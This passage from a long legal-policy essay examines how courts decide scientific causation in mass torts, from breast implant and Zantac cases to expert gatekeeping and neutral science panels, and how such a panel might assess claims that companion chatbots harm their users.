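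The lawsuits deserve less credit for answering the question of causation. Angell says the manufacturers began to fund serious safety studies after the 1992 restriction because the FDA pushed them to. The agency had already demanded safety data in 1988, when there were few suits, so some of this research would probably have happened without the lawsuits. Publicity from the trials also made the research harder to do well, because women who had heard that implants were dangerous were more likely to report symptoms. Plaintiffs' lawyers subpoenaed the researchers and institutions behind the major studies, and the largest subpoenas demanded what amounted to millions of documents. Angell worried that this would discourage scientists from studying implants.

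### What manufacturers could learn

Manufacturers could learn little from the verdicts about how to make implants safer. A stronger shell would have prevented some ruptures, but thousands of women with implants would still have developed connective tissue diseases by coincidence, and many would have sued. Claims also rose fastest after a television programme, a large verdict and an FDA decision, none of which a manufacturer could prevent by changing the design. Leaving the business was a surer way to avoid new claims, and Dow Corning and Bristol-Myers Squibb both left in March 1992.

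Dow Corning had sold implants for decades without a good long-term study, so when the suits came it had no such evidence to show a jury. Once independent researchers had done those studies, manufacturers won most of their cases. If Dow Corning had paid for a study like the Mayo Clinic's in the 1980s, it might have avoided some of the verdicts and perhaps the bankruptcy. Research helped manufacturers in court, which is the opposite of what Wendy Wagner's argument about chosen ignorance predicts.

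Her argument assumes that plaintiffs lose when there is no research, but in the early implant trials they often won. When juries will find causation without studies, a company that believes its product is safe has a strong reason to fund research. That reason became weaker as judges began to demand scientific evidence from plaintiffs.

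## Whether judges can screen out unreliable experts

An expert can mislead a jury only if a judge has let him testify. In what is called gatekeeping, the judge decides before trial whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. If judges do this well, juries choose only between competent experts, and the complaint that verdicts are erratic is much weaker. Bad gatekeeping makes injured people lose without a trial and still lets weak claims through.

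### From general acceptance to reliability

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a murder defendant wanted to call an expert on an early lie detector. A federal appeals court ruled the testimony inadmissible because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. Some states still use this test. It is easy to apply because the judge only has to find out what specialists think, but it keeps out sound new work until they accept it. It also does little to keep out a poor method that a whole field accepts.

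In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts. Two families had blamed Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, for their sons' birth defects. Published studies had found no link, but the families' experts reanalysed the data and disagreed. The lower courts rejected the experts' work because the field did not accept it. The Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's method themselves. They may consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. If an expert said a chatbot had caused a user's psychosis, the judge might ask how often the same method would wrongly attribute an illness to a chatbot. The families still lost, because the appeals court excluded their experts again under the new test.

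In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, finding "too great an analytical gap" between the data and their opinion. It also told appeals courts to overturn such decisions only for abuse of discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same expert, and the appeals courts can uphold both.

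*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the screening to experts who are not scientists. The expert in that case was an engineer who inspected a tyre by sight and touch and blamed its blowout on a defect. A software engineer who testifies that a better filter would have stopped a chatbot's reply must therefore pass the same test as an epidemiologist.

### What the 2023 amendment changed

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert to have sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to have applied the methods reliably to the case. Many judges applied these requirements loosely. If an expert had ignored half the relevant studies, those judges left it to the other side's lawyer to tell the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, gives this as a reason for amending Rule 702. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that whoever calls the expert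 must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements.

The judge still does not decide who is right. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that an expert's work is reliable but only a 30% chance that the chatbot caused the illness, she should let the expert testify.

Courts have applied the amendment unevenly. IADC, an association of defence lawyers, sorts the federal appeals courts by how firmly they have supported it. State courts follow their own rules, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business advocacy group, lists six states that have moved to the federal approach since the amendment.

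California, where many AI developers are based, is not among the six. Its courts still use a version of the *Frye* test for new scientific techniques, but since *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) its judges have also been gatekeepers of expert testimony. Sargon, a small dental implant company with annual profits of about $100,000, claimed that the university had botched a clinical trial of its implant. Its expert compared Sargon with the industry's leaders and estimated lost profits of $220 million to more than $1 billion. The state's supreme court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this estimate as speculation, but warned judges not to choose between competing expert opinions.

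In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a California appeals court applied that warning. A railway worker had died of non-Hodgkin lymphoma after years of breathing diesel exhaust, and the trial judge excluded the family's three experts because he saw too large a gap between the studies and the experts' conclusion. The appeals court reversed his decision, holding that experts could draw a conclusion from many studies together even if no single study proved it.

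The two decisions are consistent. Sargon's expert relied on companies that hardly resembled Sargon, while the experts in *Garner* made a debatable judgment about relevant research. An expert who used studies of social media to explain what a chatbot did to a teenager would fall somewhere between them, and California judges could reasonably disagree about whether to admit her testimony.

### Evidence produced by AI

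Rule 702 already applies when an expert uses an AI system to form an opinion. But a lawyer might skip the expert and show the jury a program's printout stating that a chatbot probably caused a user's breakdown. Proposed Rule 707 would hold the printout to the same standard as an expert's testimony.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft rule on machine-generated evidence for comment in August 2025. Most people who commented thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought the rule was premature. In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now. Its new draft covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the result. The committee that supervises the drafters sent the rule back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated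 Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version can take effect for more than three years.

### Whether judges understand the science

Gatekeeping makes verdicts more accurate only if judges can tell good work from bad, and the best-known studies are discouraging. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state trial judges, about nine in ten of whom approved of the gatekeeping role. When asked how they would apply each *Daubert* factor, most showed that they clearly understood general acceptance (82%) and peer review (71%). But only about 5% clearly understood falsifiability (whether some possible result would show a theory to be wrong), and only 4% error rates.

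Many of the other answers were too vague to score, so some of those judges may have understood more than they said. A judge who cannot define falsifiability in a telephone interview may also recognise an untested theory once the other side's lawyer points it out.

In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges to consider a sexual harassment case in which the plaintiff's expert wanted to present a study. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read about one with no control group, a confounding factor or an experimenter who could have influenced the results. The researchers also varied whether a journal had published the study. About one in six judges would have admitted it, and neither its quality nor its publication made a significant difference.

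This is more worrying than the survey because the judges failed at the task itself. But each of the eight versions had only 18 judges, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The judges also did not hear from an opposing expert, who would normally have pointed out the missing control group.

Judges became stricter for a while. In a study for RAND, a research institute, Dixon and Gill (2001) examined 399 federal opinions from 1980 to 1999. Judges excluded about half of the challenged evidence before *Daubert* and about 70% in the mid-1990s, after which the share fell. Challenges also became more than twice as likely to lead to summary judgment, in which the judge decides the case without a trial, and over 90% of those judgments went against plaintiffs. The later fall in exclusions may mean that lawyers had learned to choose better experts or that judges had become less strict,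 but the opinions do not show which.

A state's choice between the *Frye* and *Daubert* tests seems to matter less than lawyers suppose. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, studied how often defendants moved cases from state court to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If *Daubert* excludes more experts than *Frye*, defendants should move more cases out of *Frye* states, and fewer once a state adopts *Daubert*. But adopting *Daubert* had no significant effect on how often defendants moved cases, either when the study compared Connecticut, which adopted it in 1997, with New York, which kept *Frye*, or when it looked at more states. Cheng and Yoon suggest that the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert* made judges more alert to bad science, whichever test their state used. Helland and Klick (2012) examined state cases in *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?* and also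 found little sign that adopting *Daubert* made a difference.

None of these studies compares judges' decisions with the truth. A large litigation at least shows whether several judges reach the same answer on much the same evidence.

### How courts disagreed about Zantac

Zantac was a popular heartburn drug until 2020, when the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw it. Tests had shown that its active ingredient, ranitidine, could break down into NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Thousands of users with cancer sued, and the federal cases went to Judge Robin Rosenberg in Florida. In December 2022 she excluded the plaintiffs' experts in a 341-page order, according to SDFLA Blog's *Oral Argument in Zantac MDL* (2025).

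JD Supra's *The Zantac Rule 702 Order* summarises the flaws Judge Rosenberg found. The experts used opaque methods and relied heavily on statistically insignificant results and on studies of exposures very different from taking Zantac. The plaintiffs had also argued that they need not prove general causation because everyone agreed that NDMA could cause cancer. Rosenberg replied that the question was about ranitidine, the drug sold as Zantac. Courthouse News Service's *11th Circuit open to reviving class action over heartburn drug* (2025) reports that more than 2,450 users lost their cases.

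Nearly 75,000 people had sued in Delaware's courts, and almost 80% of them had originally registered elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony*. In May 2024 Judge Vivian Medinilla let their experts testify, although the manufacturers argued that the experts' reports had the same flaws Rosenberg had found. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony* reports that she thought the experts could focus on NDMA instead of ranitidine, did not have to say how large a dose was harmful, and should benefit from a "liberal thrust" in favour of admitting experts.

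The choice between NDMA and ranitidine matters because a chemical that causes cancer in large doses may do no detectable harm in the amount a pill contains. AI cases could raise the same problem if an expert shows that flattery can deepen a person's delusions but not that a particular chatbot flatters its users enough to do so.

In July 2025 Delaware's supreme court unanimously reversed Medinilla. Marshall Dennehey's *Delaware Supreme Court's Reversal of Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that the court rejected the "liberal thrust" approach and required experts on general causation to address the product itself. This brought Delaware into line with the federal court. Much of the disagreement had been about law, and an appeal can correct legal mistakes, so the Zantac cases are weaker evidence of noise than they first appear.

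But the correction took 13 months. In October 2024, between the two Delaware rulings, the manufacturer GSK agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 state cases, or roughly $27,500 each. Under Rosenberg's ruling, claims based on the same science were worth nothing. GSK had other reasons to settle, such as calming its investors, but it would probably have paid less if Medinilla had excluded the experts.

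Courts in other states have mostly favoured the manufacturers. In May 2024, a Chicago jury found for them in the first Zantac trial to reach a verdict, rejecting a claim that a judge had allowed to go to trial. King & Spalding, which represents the manufacturer Boehringer Ingelheim, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld summary judgment in July 2026 against a man who blamed Zantac for his prostate cancer. *Phila. judge on Zantac cases says wife-defendant link is ridiculous* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers in Philadelphia were trying that month to remove the judge due to make a key ruling. Rosenberg's own decision is before the federal appeals court in Atlanta, which heard arguments in October 2025 and had apparently not ruled by November 2026, almost four years after her order.

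### The acetaminophen and autism cases

Hundreds of families claim that taking acetaminophen (paracetamol), the active ingredient in Tylenol, during pregnancy caused their children's autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In December 2023 Judge Denise Cote in New York called each of their five experts on general causation "eminently qualified" but excluded them all, and about 550 cases ended. In July 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated three of the experts in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co.; Phippen v. Walgreen Co* (2026).

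The most important expert was Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health. He used Hill's list to judge whether the associations in published studies were causal, and Cote found fault with almost every step. He had analysed autism and ADHD together, which she thought hid the weakness of the evidence on autism. The studies recorded how many days women took the drug, but not the doses. Most relative risks were between 1 and 2, and nobody knew how the drug would cause either condition.

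The appeals judges replied that scientists outside court work in the same way. Other researchers had analysed the two conditions together, and so had Johnson & Johnson, Tylenol's former maker, in an internal review. Days of use were the best measure available. Hill's list requires a plausible mechanism, not a proven one, and scientists accept, on the basis of a relative risk below 2, that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer.

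The hardest dispute was about genes. Autism and ADHD run in families, and mothers with a genetic tendency towards them might also take more painkillers. Researchers can test this by comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not the other. One Norwegian study found that exposed siblings had more ADHD symptoms. A later study of the same population looked at diagnoses and found no difference. Cote accused Baccarelli of cherry-picking, or relying on convenient results and dismissing the rest. The appeals judges disagreed because he had discussed both studies and explained why sibling comparisons can understate a real effect.

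They upheld the exclusion of two other experts. One had gone through Hill's list without explaining how much weight he gave each point. The other, Stan Louie, said that taking acetaminophen for at least 28 days doubled the risk, but the studies gave an average for all women who took it for 28 days or more. If half of them took it for a month at no extra risk and the other half took it for much longer at triple the usual risk, the average would be double, and Louie would be wrong about every woman who took it for a month.

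The court told judges to take a "hard look" at an expert's reasoning without deciding whether it is correct, and admitted that this is "easier said than done". Critics think the court applied much less scrutiny than the 2023 amendment requires. Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, objects that the court focused on whether the experts' methods were generally accepted, not on whether the experts had applied those methods reliably. Schachtman Law's *Acetaminophen* defends Cote's opinion as careful and says she found many departures from scientific standards. In *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced*, defence lawyers Malinowski, Cianciola and Hutchinson (2026) make a similar complaint about the admission of experts in the social media cases.

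The appeals court was right that Baccarelli's testimony is not junk science, since he explained his choices and other specialists make similar ones. Cote may still have been right about acetaminophen. *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism, ADHD, and Intellectual Disability* (Ahlqvist et al., 2024) studied almost 2.5 million Swedish children and found slightly more autism and ADHD among those exposed, but the difference disappeared in comparisons between siblings. That study came out after her ruling. *US appeals court reverses dismissal of Tylenol cases* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the appeals court noted "numerous relevant studies" published since then.

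This dispute is better evidence than Zantac that gatekeeping is noisy, because the judges largely agreed on the rule but disagreed about whether one scientist's report satisfied it. Appeals courts are also supposed to defer to the trial judge on this question, so three different appeals judges might well have upheld her ruling.

The cases are still far from a jury. Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits* reports that the appeals court refused in October 2026 to reconsider its decision. Tylenol's current maker has called the ruling procedural and plans to challenge the experts' reliability again, according to Kenvue's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Ruling*. Even if the court lets the experts testify, each family must prove specific causation, meaning that the drug caused its own child's condition. One analysis that combined several studies put the relative risk for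 autism at 1.19, which means a 16% probability that the drug caused an exposed child's autism. The strongest study the families cite gives a relative risk of 2.43 for ADHD, or a 59% probability, but its confidence interval runs from 1.41 to 4.21, which corresponds to probabilities of 29% to 76%.

### Why mistakes at the gate fall on plaintiffs

A jury can still reject testimony from a plaintiff's expert whom the judge wrongly admitted. But the plaintiff has the burden of proof, so wrongly excluding their only expert on general causation ends the case. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) ended suits against Lockheed Martin for this reason after upholding the exclusion of two experts. A defendant who loses an expert can still win by attacking the plaintiff's evidence.

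Screening therefore reduces false findings of causation but also causes courts to miss some cases in which the product did cause the harm. The table uses invented figures for 100 products, half of which cause the harm that plaintiffs allege. When juries hear the plaintiffs' experts, they find causation for 80% of the harmful products and 40% of the harmless ones.

| Screening by judges | Harmful products found | Harmful products missed | Harmless products blamed |
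|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Admits half the experts at random | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Much research: admits 90% of experts who are right and 30% who are wrong | 36 | 14 | 6 |
| Little research: admits 30% of experts who are right and 10% who are wrong | 12 | 38 | 2 |

Screening cuts the number of mistakes from 30 to 20 when there is plenty of research, but raises it to 40 when there is little. That is no better than admitting experts at random, even though the judges are still three times as likely to admit an expert who is right as one who is wrong. A new harm has few studies behind it, so even a correct expert has to reason from indirect evidence. Juries would probably also do worse with little research, which these figures don't take into account. Someone who thinks wrongly blaming a useful product is much worse than missing a harmful one might still prefer strict screening.

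Errors matter more in coordinated litigation, where one judge can rule on general causation for hundreds of plaintiffs at once. Her mistake affects every case, so random errors cannot cancel out, and the defendant pays either nothing or a great deal. A chatbot developer would learn little from such a ruling about how to make its product safer.

Strict screening of experts also strengthens the incentive Wendy Wagner described to avoid research, since a developer that never investigates what its chatbot does to users may never face a jury. Judges could reduce this problem by pausing cases instead of ending them when the research is limited but growing. Plaintiffs would not have to meet a new filing deadline, and the manufacturer would not win permanently because studies were lacking. However, a pause leaves both sides uncertain for years, and it helps only if somebody does the research. In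 *Hall v. Baxter*, the Oregon breast implant case, the judge excluded the plaintiffs' experts but delayed the effect of his ruling until a national panel of neutral scientists had reported.

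## Whether court-appointed scientists decide causation better

A judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint her own. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, she can choose a scientist, set the questions and have the scientist report to both parties. Lawyers for either side can then question the scientist under oath before trial, and again in front of the jury. The parties usually pay the scientist's fees. A witness whom neither side hired could be very helpful to jurors if one expert says a chatbot caused a young man's psychosis and another says it didn't.

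Judges rarely use the rule, though. In *Neutral Science Panels*, a study for the federal courts' research centre, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) advise judges to save panels for extraordinary cases. Suitable scientists are hard to find and often too busy to serve, and the judge has to manage people who may know nothing about litigation. American judges also expect the parties to bring the evidence. A judge who picks the one witness the jury is likely to trust may come close to deciding the case herself.

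Two federal judges appointed panels in the breast implant litigation in 1996, after the first large studies had come out, but they did so in very different ways.

### Judge Jones's advisers

Judge Robert Jones in Oregon had about 70 implant cases and 25 motions to exclude the plaintiffs' experts. He wanted advice on those motions rather than more witnesses, so he used the court's inherent power to appoint technical advisers instead of Rule 706. He asked his cousin Richard Jones, a retired biochemistry professor whom the state's medical researchers knew well, to help find them, and neither side's lawyers objected.

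The cousin started with about 75 names. He telephoned the most likely candidates and asked those who were available to state in writing that they had no involvement in implant litigation. He had to go to Seattle for a neutral rheumatologist, because most of Oregon's rheumatologists had endorsed a prominent colleague's article in a local newspaper, which said that implants did not cause connective tissue disease. No local toxicologist was able or willing to serve, and the judge eventually appointed a chemist instead. The first choice for epidemiology withdrew over a conflict of interest, and Merwyn Greenlick, who had been helping with the search, took his place.

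Over four days in August 1996, both sides' experts presented their evidence one subject at a time. Judge Jones, the advisers and the opposing lawyers questioned them, but Jones did not allow questions about bias or who had paid for the research. He then asked the advisers whether the plaintiffs' experts had used sound reasoning and reliable data, and whether the data supported their conclusions. He also asked what other evidence could justify a finding of causation if epidemiology was inconclusive, and whether studies of recognised diseases were relevant to an "atypical" one.

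The advisers wrote their reports without seeing each other's. Jones had not planned to let the lawyers question them, but he allowed a short hearing after the plaintiffs objected. Almost all the plaintiffs' lawyers, and some of the defendants', thought the hearing was too short.

The advisers did not fully agree. The immunologist and the rheumatologist found little support for the plaintiffs' experts. The chemist thought their methods were appropriate but some of their work was poorly documented. Greenlick thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had mostly reasoned as others in their field do. Judge Jones of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon excluded their testimony anyway, partly because none of the 16 studies they relied on showed a high enough relative risk to prove causation under Oregon law. He compared Oregon's standard with California's, under which a federal appeals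 court had required plaintiffs to show that a drug more than doubled the risk. The judge had to decide how large a risk the law required, whatever Greenlick concluded about the epidemiologists' methods.

Sanders and Kaye (1997), in *Expert Advice on Silicone Implants*, point out gaps between Judge Jones's reasoning and his advisers' reports. They also argue that his opinion depended heavily on what these plaintiffs' experts said, so a court that heard different experts could reach a different result. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because the cases settled. Nearly all of Oregon's state-court implant cases settled too, which Jones attributed partly to having held the hearing jointly with a state judge.

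### Judge Pointer's national panel

Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who ran the coordinated federal cases, had turned down a manufacturer's proposal for a national panel in 1994 because he thought it would cost too much and the science was changing too fast. By 1996 the two sides had swapped positions. Plaintiffs' lawyers feared that judges around the country would appoint local panels and use them to exclude experts, and one described a national panel as "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive". The manufacturers now objected that a judge who handled only the pretrial stage had no power to appoint trial witnesses. Pointer appointed a national panel anyway, under Rule 706.

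Pointer left the search to six people, led by Margaret Berger, the scholar who proposed the following year that courts stop requiring proof of general causation. The six sold their shares in the companies involved and contacted hundreds of scientists over six months. They wanted active researchers, preferably full professors, who had not studied implants or taken a public position on them. Candidates had to sign a form certifying that they had no close ties to the parties. One said by phone that he had no conflicts, but when the form arrived he admitted that a manufacturer had recently paid him a five-figure sum to testify. All four scientists Pointer eventually appointed had refused at least once.

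The four were an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. Pointer asked whether existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants caused or worsened recognised or "atypical" connective tissue diseases, or immune system disorders. He also asked whether a qualified scientist could reasonably disagree with their answers. He told them to review the research, not to do their own or examine patients, and to apply their own fields' standards of proof. A plaintiffs' lawyer objected to this last instruction, because scientists usually want more certainty than a preponderance of the evidence. The objection was fair, because the court had to decide whether causation was more likely than not, and a panel that reports only whether scientists would call something a cause doesn't answer that question.

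The parties sent the panel more than 2,000 documents. In November 1998 the four scientists reported that they had found no reliable scientific basis for the plaintiffs' claims about these diseases. Each scientist wrote a chapter, and all four signed the full report.

The scientists on the panel had expected their report to be their main product, but under Rule 706 their testimony was. In February 1999 each side had up to three hours with each scientist, and in April the lawyers questioned them on video for eight days. Pointer ruled that the lawyers could ask about the panel's conversations and, within limits, see their notes. Some were appalled. One thought the report should be judged on its merit, like any other scientific paper.

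| | Judge Jones's advisers | Judge Pointer's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before the judge | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Time from search to finish | About 4 months | About 3 years |
| Cost | $76,000 | $2.3 million, including lawyers for the panel and video editing |
| Cost per case | About $1,100 | About $84 |
| Who paid | The parties | The courts paid $734,000 and the parties the rest |
| Questioning by the parties | One short hearing | Two rounds of testimony under oath |

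The national panel cost 30 times as much in total but far less per case. More than half the money went to lawyers to represent the four scientists and to editing the videos.

### The dispute over a panellist's ties

While questioning the panel, plaintiffs' lawyers discovered that one member had asked manufacturers to support a medical conference unrelated to implants. The panellist had disclosed a $5,000 contribution from one manufacturer but not $500 from another, and had also received $750 for attending a half-day meeting. A statistician who helped with the report was doing work funded by a foreign subsidiary of one of the companies, and nobody had checked the statistician for conflicts. The form told panellists to notify the selection panel of any new ties, but that panel had since disbanded.

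The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove the whole panel and withdraw its report. He refused, finding that the contacts had not affected the panellist's work and that his own instructions had been unclear. He added that excluding everyone with industry funding would have ruled out many of the academics best qualified to serve. But he let the plaintiffs question the panellist about the matter at length on video, so that any jury that saw the testimony could judge for itself.

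Pointer was probably right about the work, since the other three members had reached the same conclusion. But the payments gave plaintiffs a reason to distrust a panel they had asked for. He blamed the trouble on a "cultural chasm". Scientists mostly judge a study by its content and may take questions about motive as an insult, whereas lawyers assume money can influence people without their noticing.

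### What the panels changed

Both panels' findings agreed with those of the Institute of Medicine's committee in 1999. This is good evidence that the panels judged the science competently, but it is weaker than agreement among three separate experiments would be, because all the reviewers relied on much the same studies.

Pointer's panel had less effect on trials than he had hoped. By March 2001, almost two years after the filming, technicians were still editing the videos and most of the cases had settled. In the Washington case of the lawyer who blamed her implants for scleroderma, the judge did not let the jury hear the panel's findings. The judge later overturned her $10 million award for lack of reliable evidence.

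The panel had more influence on settlements. Pointer told Hooper and colleagues that cases settled at about the same rate as before, but claims for connective tissue disease had lost much of their value. The legal scholar Howard Erichson thinks the prospect of the report helped produce Dow Corning's $3.2 billion settlement in 1998. Federal judges also cited the report when they excluded plaintiffs' experts. One defence lawyer said it gave judges without scientific training the courage to rule.

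It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the panel. Manufacturers were already winning most trials by 1997, and any judge could read the published studies. The panel probably sped up a change that was under way. If Pointer had accepted the manufacturer's proposal in 1994, the panel would have had far fewer studies to review, and it might have had to report that nobody knew the answer.

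The panellists thought the effort was worthwhile. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000, the epidemiologist Barbara Hulka and fellow panellists recommended that courts use such panels more often, because the panels bring "unbiased information about complex scientific and medical issues" into the courtroom. In interviews for Hooper and colleagues' study, they were more critical of the process. They had no chair or central staff and were unsure when they could consult colleagues. One stopped asking people in her department for help after she learned that the lawyers would receive their names. Most panellists thought they could have finished in a year with firmer deadlines.

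### Jasanoff's objection to neutral experts

Jasanoff doubts that any panel can be neutral in the way judges hope. Somebody has to decide which sciences matter, how to define the disease and how the experts will hear the evidence, and each decision can favour one side. Pointer's panel, unlike Jones's, had no chemist, although plaintiffs argued that silicone behaved like silica, a mineral associated with immune disease in exposed workers. Leaving one out implied that this question did not need neutral review. Jasanoff also notes that the judges screened experts for financial ties more carefully than for intellectual commitments. Jones disclosed that his wife had had implants since the late 1970s and was satisfied with them, but he stayed on the case.

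The two judges chose different experts, in different ways, and gave them different tasks, but these choices seem to have made little difference to the findings on recognised diseases. Both panels found little support for the plaintiffs. Pointer's panel got advice from a polymer chemist, but too late to influence its report. One panellist thought the chemistry no longer mattered, because the panel had found no disturbance of the immune system for it to explain.

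Jasanoff is more persuasive about the "atypical" disease, which a panel that relied mainly on epidemiology would probably miss. Framing also affects which diseases a panel considers. Pointer's selection panel considered adding a cancer specialist but decided against it, and researchers later linked implants to a rare lymphoma. A cancer specialist probably could not have found that link in 1998, but nobody should have read the report as clearing implants of diseases it did not cover.

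Her criticism also applies to the alternatives. When the parties hire the experts, their lawyers decide which sciences the jury hears about and how to describe the disease. A judge who appoints a panel at least has to make those choices openly, and the parties can object before the scientists start work.

### The C8 panel

In the implant litigation, the court appointed scientists after tens of thousands of women had sued. People living near a DuPont factory in West Virginia instead agreed to wait for scientists' findings. The factory had contaminated drinking water there and in Ohio with the chemical C8, or PFOA. In 2005 a state court approved a class action settlement that left general causation to a panel of three epidemiologists. According to Inside Class Actions' *Sixth Circuit Applies Offensive Collateral Estoppel in Subsequent Mass Tort Proceedings* (2022), residents could sue over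 an injury or death only if the panel found a "probable link" between C8 and the disease. In return, DuPont would not contest general causation for the linked diseases. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dupont case* adds that residents could not sue until the panel had finished.

A probable link meant a connection was more likely than not, so the C8 Science Panel used a standard much like the court's. Unlike the implant panels, it also did its own research. It had data on about 70,000 residents, according to Claims Journal's *C8 Science Panel Releases Final Report in West Virginia* (2012). West Virginia University, which now keeps the data, says the panel did further studies with the same people.

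The work took more than seven years. The C8 Science Panel found probable links between C8 and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It rejected many others. Its *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) found no probable link to any other cancer it considered, and its *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease* (2012) found none to lupus, rheumatoid arthritis, or multiple sclerosis. In a separate report, the panel linked C8 to high cholesterol but not to heart disease. A jury that heard about one woman with lupus and a contaminated well might not have drawn these distinctions.

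More than 3,500 residents then sued. DuPont lost three bellwether trials, and in February 2017 it and Chemours, a company it had spun off, settled the claims for $670.7 million, or about $190,000 per claim. Some later cases still went to trial, including one in which a jury awarded roughly $40 million to Travis Abbott, who had had testicular cancer, and his wife. The judge had held that the three earlier verdicts also resolved whether DuPont owed a duty, had breached it and could have foreseen the harm, which left little to decide except specific causation and damages. The Supreme Court declined to review the case, *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Abbott*, in 2023. Justice Thomas dissented because he had serious doubts about letting a few trials bind a defendant in later ones.

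The panel therefore removed one source of inconsistency between cases but not the others. Every jury had to accept that C8 could cause testicular cancer, yet the Abbotts' award was about 200 times the average settlement. Some of that gap may reflect the severity of Mr. Abbott's illness, but a science panel does not decide damages.

Agreeing to a panel in advance can also bind the parties to findings that later research contradicts. West Virginia Record's *Science panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list* notes that class members could not bring C8 claims over any disease the panel had not linked. If later research shows that the panel missed one, they have already given up their claims. A panel can also link a disease that later research does not support. *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* argues that a probable link was a device for settling a lawsuit, not a scientific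 finding of causation, and that newer studies show no clear causal relationship between C8 and kidney cancer or thyroid disease. Scientists have not settled the matter. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified C8 as carcinogenic to humans, but it considered the evidence from studies of people limited.

Even so, this was a better way to decide general causation than the implant trials. DuPont and the residents accepted the panel before either knew what it would find, and the research came before the verdicts. The arrangement also removed some of the incentive to stay ignorant that Wendy Wagner described, because DuPont could no longer win on general causation just because nobody had done the studies.

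### How a panel on AI might work

The implant and C8 panels studied silicone and a chemical, not software, so any design for an AI panel is partly guesswork. Their experience with conflicts of interest should apply fairly directly, but the suggestions below about models and logs are inferences.

Suppose 500 families claim a companion chatbot caused psychosis in its users. The panel would need an epidemiologist to compare rates of illness, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis, a researcher who runs experiments on how people respond to chatbots, and a machine-learning specialist who can test the model. Without the machine-learning specialist, the others might assume the chatbot is the same for everyone, like a pill, when its behaviour depends on the user, the length of the conversation and the model version. A single expert might be enough for a narrower dispute, such as whether a software update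 made a robotaxi brake later.

The court should ask a panel for more than a yes or no answer. The panel could estimate the relative risk for different kinds of users, with a range, and say which conclusions are more likely than not and which meet the usual scientific standard. The judge could then apply the state's law to those figures. A panel is poorly suited to assessing breach causation because that depends on what one safeguard would have done in one conversation. A specialist might test that separately by replaying the conversation.

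#### Access to models and logs

Pointer's panel could work from published research because by 1998 there was plenty of it. A panel studying harm from AI might find very little in journals, so it should be able to collect data, as the C8 panel did. The developer would have to provide the version of the model each plaintiff used, the hidden instructions it ran with, its safety tests and a large sample of conversations with users' names removed.

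The sample would have to be very large. In the earlier example, 10 in every 100,000 teenagers develop a disorder each year without using a chatbot. In a one-year study of 70,000 users and 70,000 non-users, each group about the size of the population in the C8 data, there would be about 7 cases among the non-users. If the relative risk were 3, there would be about 21 among the users, which would be fairly convincing. If it were 1.2, there would be about 8, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. With five million people in each group, a relative risk of 1.2 would produce about 600 cases among users and 500 among non-users, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

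Only developers have records of so many users, but they usually don't know who became ill. The panel would have to link the developers' logs to medical records, with strong privacy protection. It would also have to account for the possibility that troubled people use chatbots more. One way would be to find cases where a developer gave some users a new version before others, and compare how the two groups fared. If the developer chose the early group at random, the groups should have been equally healthy to begin with.

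#### Finding experts without ties

Courts would probably have trouble finding neutral machine-learning specialists, as they did with toxicologists in the implant cases, because many people in the field have ties to AI companies. Public statements could also disqualify experts, as the newspaper article disqualified most of Oregon's rheumatologists. A developer would doubt the neutrality of a researcher who has campaigned against companion chatbots, as the families would doubt that of a former employee.

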